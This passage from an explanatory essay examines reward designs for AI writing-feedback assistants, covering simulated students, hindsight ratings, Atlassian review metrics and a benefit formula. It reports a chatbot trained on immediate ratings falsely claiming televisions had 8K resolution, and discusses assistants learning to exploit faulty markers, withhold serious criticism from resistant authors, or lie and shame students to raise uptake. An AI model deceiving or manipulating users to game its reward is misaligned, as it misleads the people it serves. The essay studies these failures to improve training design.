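Another approach is to score the revised work instead of counting changes. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) used a language model in place of students, because asking students to revise an essay after every training example would take far too long. Their data came from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, in which students wrote a letter about minimum wages and automation, got comments from three classmates and revised it. The researchers used 291 of the 363 sets of drafts, comments and revisions for training.

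The researchers first trained one copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to revise essays as the students had, and another copy to write comments as the classmates had. The commenting model then wrote several sets of comments on each draft. The revising model produced one revision for each set, and GPT-4 marked the revisions using the course's scoring guide. The researchers then trained the commenting model to write comments more like those that led to the best revision and less like those that led to the worst. They repeated this process for three rounds.

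To test the result, they used a different simulated student, based on GPT-3.5. Its revisions scored an average of 80.0 out of 100 with comments from the best version of the trained model, and 77.0 with comments from GPT-4. With comments from a model trained only to imitate classmates' comments, without any reward for better revisions, the average was 79.4, so most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from imitation and the reward added 0.6 points. In the best version, the second and third rounds brought no further gain.

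The comments also changed in ways that depended on the simulated student. They contained less praise, which fits the evidence that praise contributes little to performance, and focused more on particular words, sentences and paragraphs. This shift towards local comments was strongest when the researchers set the simulated student to make few edits, because, according to Nair and colleagues, such a student is more likely to carry out small, local suggestions. They saw the shift as desirable because the model had made few local comments at first. But it also shows that a model trained on the responses of writers who are reluctant to revise may learn to suggest smaller changes.

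The simulated students didn't revise quite as real students did. In a sample of ten essays, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the comments they had received and 1.4 that went beyond them. The simulated student that produced the best training results averaged 2.4 and 1.3. Real students' revisions were also better overall. More capable models could probably imitate the edits more closely, but that wouldn't mean they had reproduced the reasons behind them. A simulated student has no other deadlines, and nothing in this training would make it resent a comment as a person might. Nair and colleagues didn't test the comments on real students, and they warn against using simulations as a substitute for them.

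### Rating advice after its consequences

A third approach still uses people's ratings but collects them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings can reward an assistant for misleading people. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly predicting whether they will be happy with their purchase, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. The chatbot can get a high rating by raising the customer's hopes, whether or not the product is good.

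The researchers trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see some features of the products. In the usual method, a simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In their alternative, hindsight simulation, the customer rated it only after making a decision and learning whether the product met their needs. During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but customers made worse purchases. A chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight simulation said that none did.

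They then tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, students likewise gave similar ratings to a chatbot that helped them repair a program and one that misled them.

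Hindsight could be especially useful for criticism, because criticism is unpleasant before its benefit appears. For example, the people who rated Kewenig and colleagues' demanding assistant lower might have rated it more highly if they had seen how much it improved their briefs.

The outcome of revising an essay is harder to simulate than the outcome of buying a television, though, because an essay's simulated mark depends on the marking model's judgement, while whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. Liang and colleagues show that an assistant gains nothing by distorting people's expectations if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told them. Even then, the assistant can still learn to recommend changes that a faulty marker overvalues.

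How people judge ignored criticism in hindsight is also hard to predict. A student who ignores a valid warning and gets a poor mark may realise that the assistant was right, or may blame it for not being clearer. If a student follows bad advice and still gets a good mark, they may never find out that the advice was bad.

### Delayed measures of real work

Developers could avoid simulation by waiting to see how real work turns out. At Atlassian, pull requests with comments from the AI reviewer took a median of 14.35 hours to finish, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. They also had fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 rather than 4.45. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found similar changes when they compared the year before the tool's wide release with the 24 weeks after it.

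Nobody randomly assigned the comments, so the two kinds of pull request may have differed in other ways. Atlassian may also have made other changes at the time of the release. Neither measure shows whether the code got better. Human reviewers might write fewer comments because the AI has already dealt with the routine faults, or because they assume it has and read less carefully. An assistant rewarded for speed could learn not to mention faults that would take a long time to fix.

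Better measures, such as the number of bugs that users later report, would take longer to collect and depend on much besides the criticism. Suppose essay marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and an assistant's criticism raises the average mark by one point. Researchers would need about 1,570 essays in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company with millions of users could collect enough essays to test an assistant as a whole, but it would need many more to learn which kinds of comments help. Models also change quickly. Atlassian's reviewer has moved from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and then to Sonnet 4, so by the time researchers have collected a year of evidence about a model, it may no longer be in use.

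Randomly withholding some comments would improve both quick and slow measures. Penda recorded warnings that half of its clinicians never saw, and Atlassian could hide a small share of its reviewer's comments. Comparing how often the code changes when each type of comment is shown or hidden would show how many changes the comments caused. A filter could then learn from those numbers instead of from every changed line.

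### What a reward should count

Even net uptake counts a corrected comma and a repaired argument equally. A better reward would add the gains from valid criticism the author acts on, then subtract the losses from invalid criticism the author acts on and a penalty for reading time. The table applies this to three invented assistants that comment on the same essay. Gains and losses are in marks out of 100, and ten minutes of the author's time counts as one mark.

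| | Trivial critic | Persuasive critic | Substantive critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Valid comments acted on | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Invalid comments acted on | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Uptake** | **90%** | **80%** | **40%** |
| Gain from valid comments | +3.6 | +12.0 | +10.0 |
| Loss from invalid comments | 0 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Cost of reading | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| **Net benefit** | **+1.6** | **+2.5** | **+8.0** |

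Ranking the assistants by uptake reverses their correct order. Counting only the gains would favour the persuasive critic, because it would leave out the damage from that critic's four bad suggestions.

Deducting marks for the author's time matters most when an assistant can add comments without limit. Suppose the substantive critic added 30 minor comments, and the author spent a minute on each and acted on ten, each of which gained 0.2 marks. The essay would improve by two marks, but the deduction for time would be three, so the net benefit would fall from 8 to 7. Without the deduction, training would push the assistant towards ever longer lists.

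The same reasoning gives a rule for when an assistant should mention a fault that it isn't sure about. Let *v* now be the probability that a single criticism is valid, with *a* and *b* still the chances that the author acts on valid and invalid criticism. If *g* is the gain from a valid change, *l* the loss from an invalid one and *t* the cost of reading, the expected benefit is

*v* × *a* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *b* × *l* − *t*.

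For a possible flaw in the main argument, suppose *g* is 5 marks, *l* is 2, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.4. The comment is then worth making if the assistant is at least 32% sure. For a small point of style, suppose *g* and *l* are both 0.2, *a* and *b* are both 0.9 and *t* is 0.1. The assistant should then be at least 78% sure before commenting. An assistant that used the same confidence threshold for every comment would raise too many doubtful points of style or leave out too many possible serious flaws.

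Developers would have to estimate all of these quantities. They could have experts judge validity in a sample of cases, and randomly withhold some comments to help measure the gains and losses. Errors in the experts' judgements would matter a great deal, because training tends to produce assistants that exploit them. For example, training would reward a persuasive critic for its worst advice if the experts mistook that advice for valid criticism.

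### The case against rewarding compliance

A more basic objection is that an assistant should state the faults it finds whether or not the author will act on them. The student asked whether the argument holds up. If it doesn't, an honest answer includes the neighbouring towns. On this view, the assistant is responsible for making its criticism accurate and clear, and the student, who is responsible for the essay, decides what to do about it.

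The formula above can violate this principle. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the main argument fails, but the student has only a 5% chance of acting on any criticism. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected benefit is 0.225 − 0.01 − 0.4, or about −0.19 marks. Training on this reward would therefore teach the assistant to say nothing about the most serious fault in the essay. Authors who resist criticism would gradually stop hearing it, including those who might have changed their minds a month later.

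The formula also gives no credit when an author justifiably rejects a criticism, for example by adding a footnote explaining why the neighbouring towns aren't comparable. Training on it would favour assistants whose users act on their criticism, even when those users would have done better to dispute it.

Manipulation is a more serious danger. Suppose the assistant falsely adds that any examiner would fail the essay, and this raises the chance that an open-minded student fixes a valid fault from 50% to 90%. Under the formula, the lie would add 0.9 × 0.4 × 5, or 1.8 marks, before any allowance for invalid criticism. The assistant might also learn to shame the student, or to praise them just before asking for a change. The false claims about 8K televisions show that training can produce unintended deception when deception raises the score. Rewarding improvement in the work carries less of this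 risk than rewarding approval, because misleading the student about the essay will often make the essay worse. But it gives no protection against falsehoods that lead to a better draft.

The opposite position also has a weakness, because criticism can state every fault and still not be useful. An assistant could mention the neighbouring towns in the fortieth item of a list, after a dozen notes on punctuation, and claim to have been completely candid. Somebody has to choose the order, wording and timing, and evidence about what people understand and use is relevant to all three choices.

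Developers could address both concerns by rewarding an assistant separately for what it criticises and how it explains the criticism. Independent judges would score whether the assistant found the most important faults and described them accurately, regardless of how the author reacted. The assistant would then tell the stubborn student about the neighbouring towns, just as it tells the open-minded one. Developers would consider authors' behaviour only when comparing accurate explanations of the same fault.

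Even then, developers should look for explanations that help people tell good criticism from bad. A manipulative style would probably raise acceptance of both valid and invalid comments, so a useful measure is the acceptance rate for valid comments minus the rate for invalid ones, *a* − *b*. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, asking students to give reasons for their choices raised this difference from 16 percentage points to 45, but overall uptake fell, so a developer who rewarded uptake would have rejected the change. Measuring the difference requires some criticisms that researchers know to be wrong. They can plant these in an experiment if the participants have agreed to take part, but shouldn't slip them into feedback on somebody's real essay.
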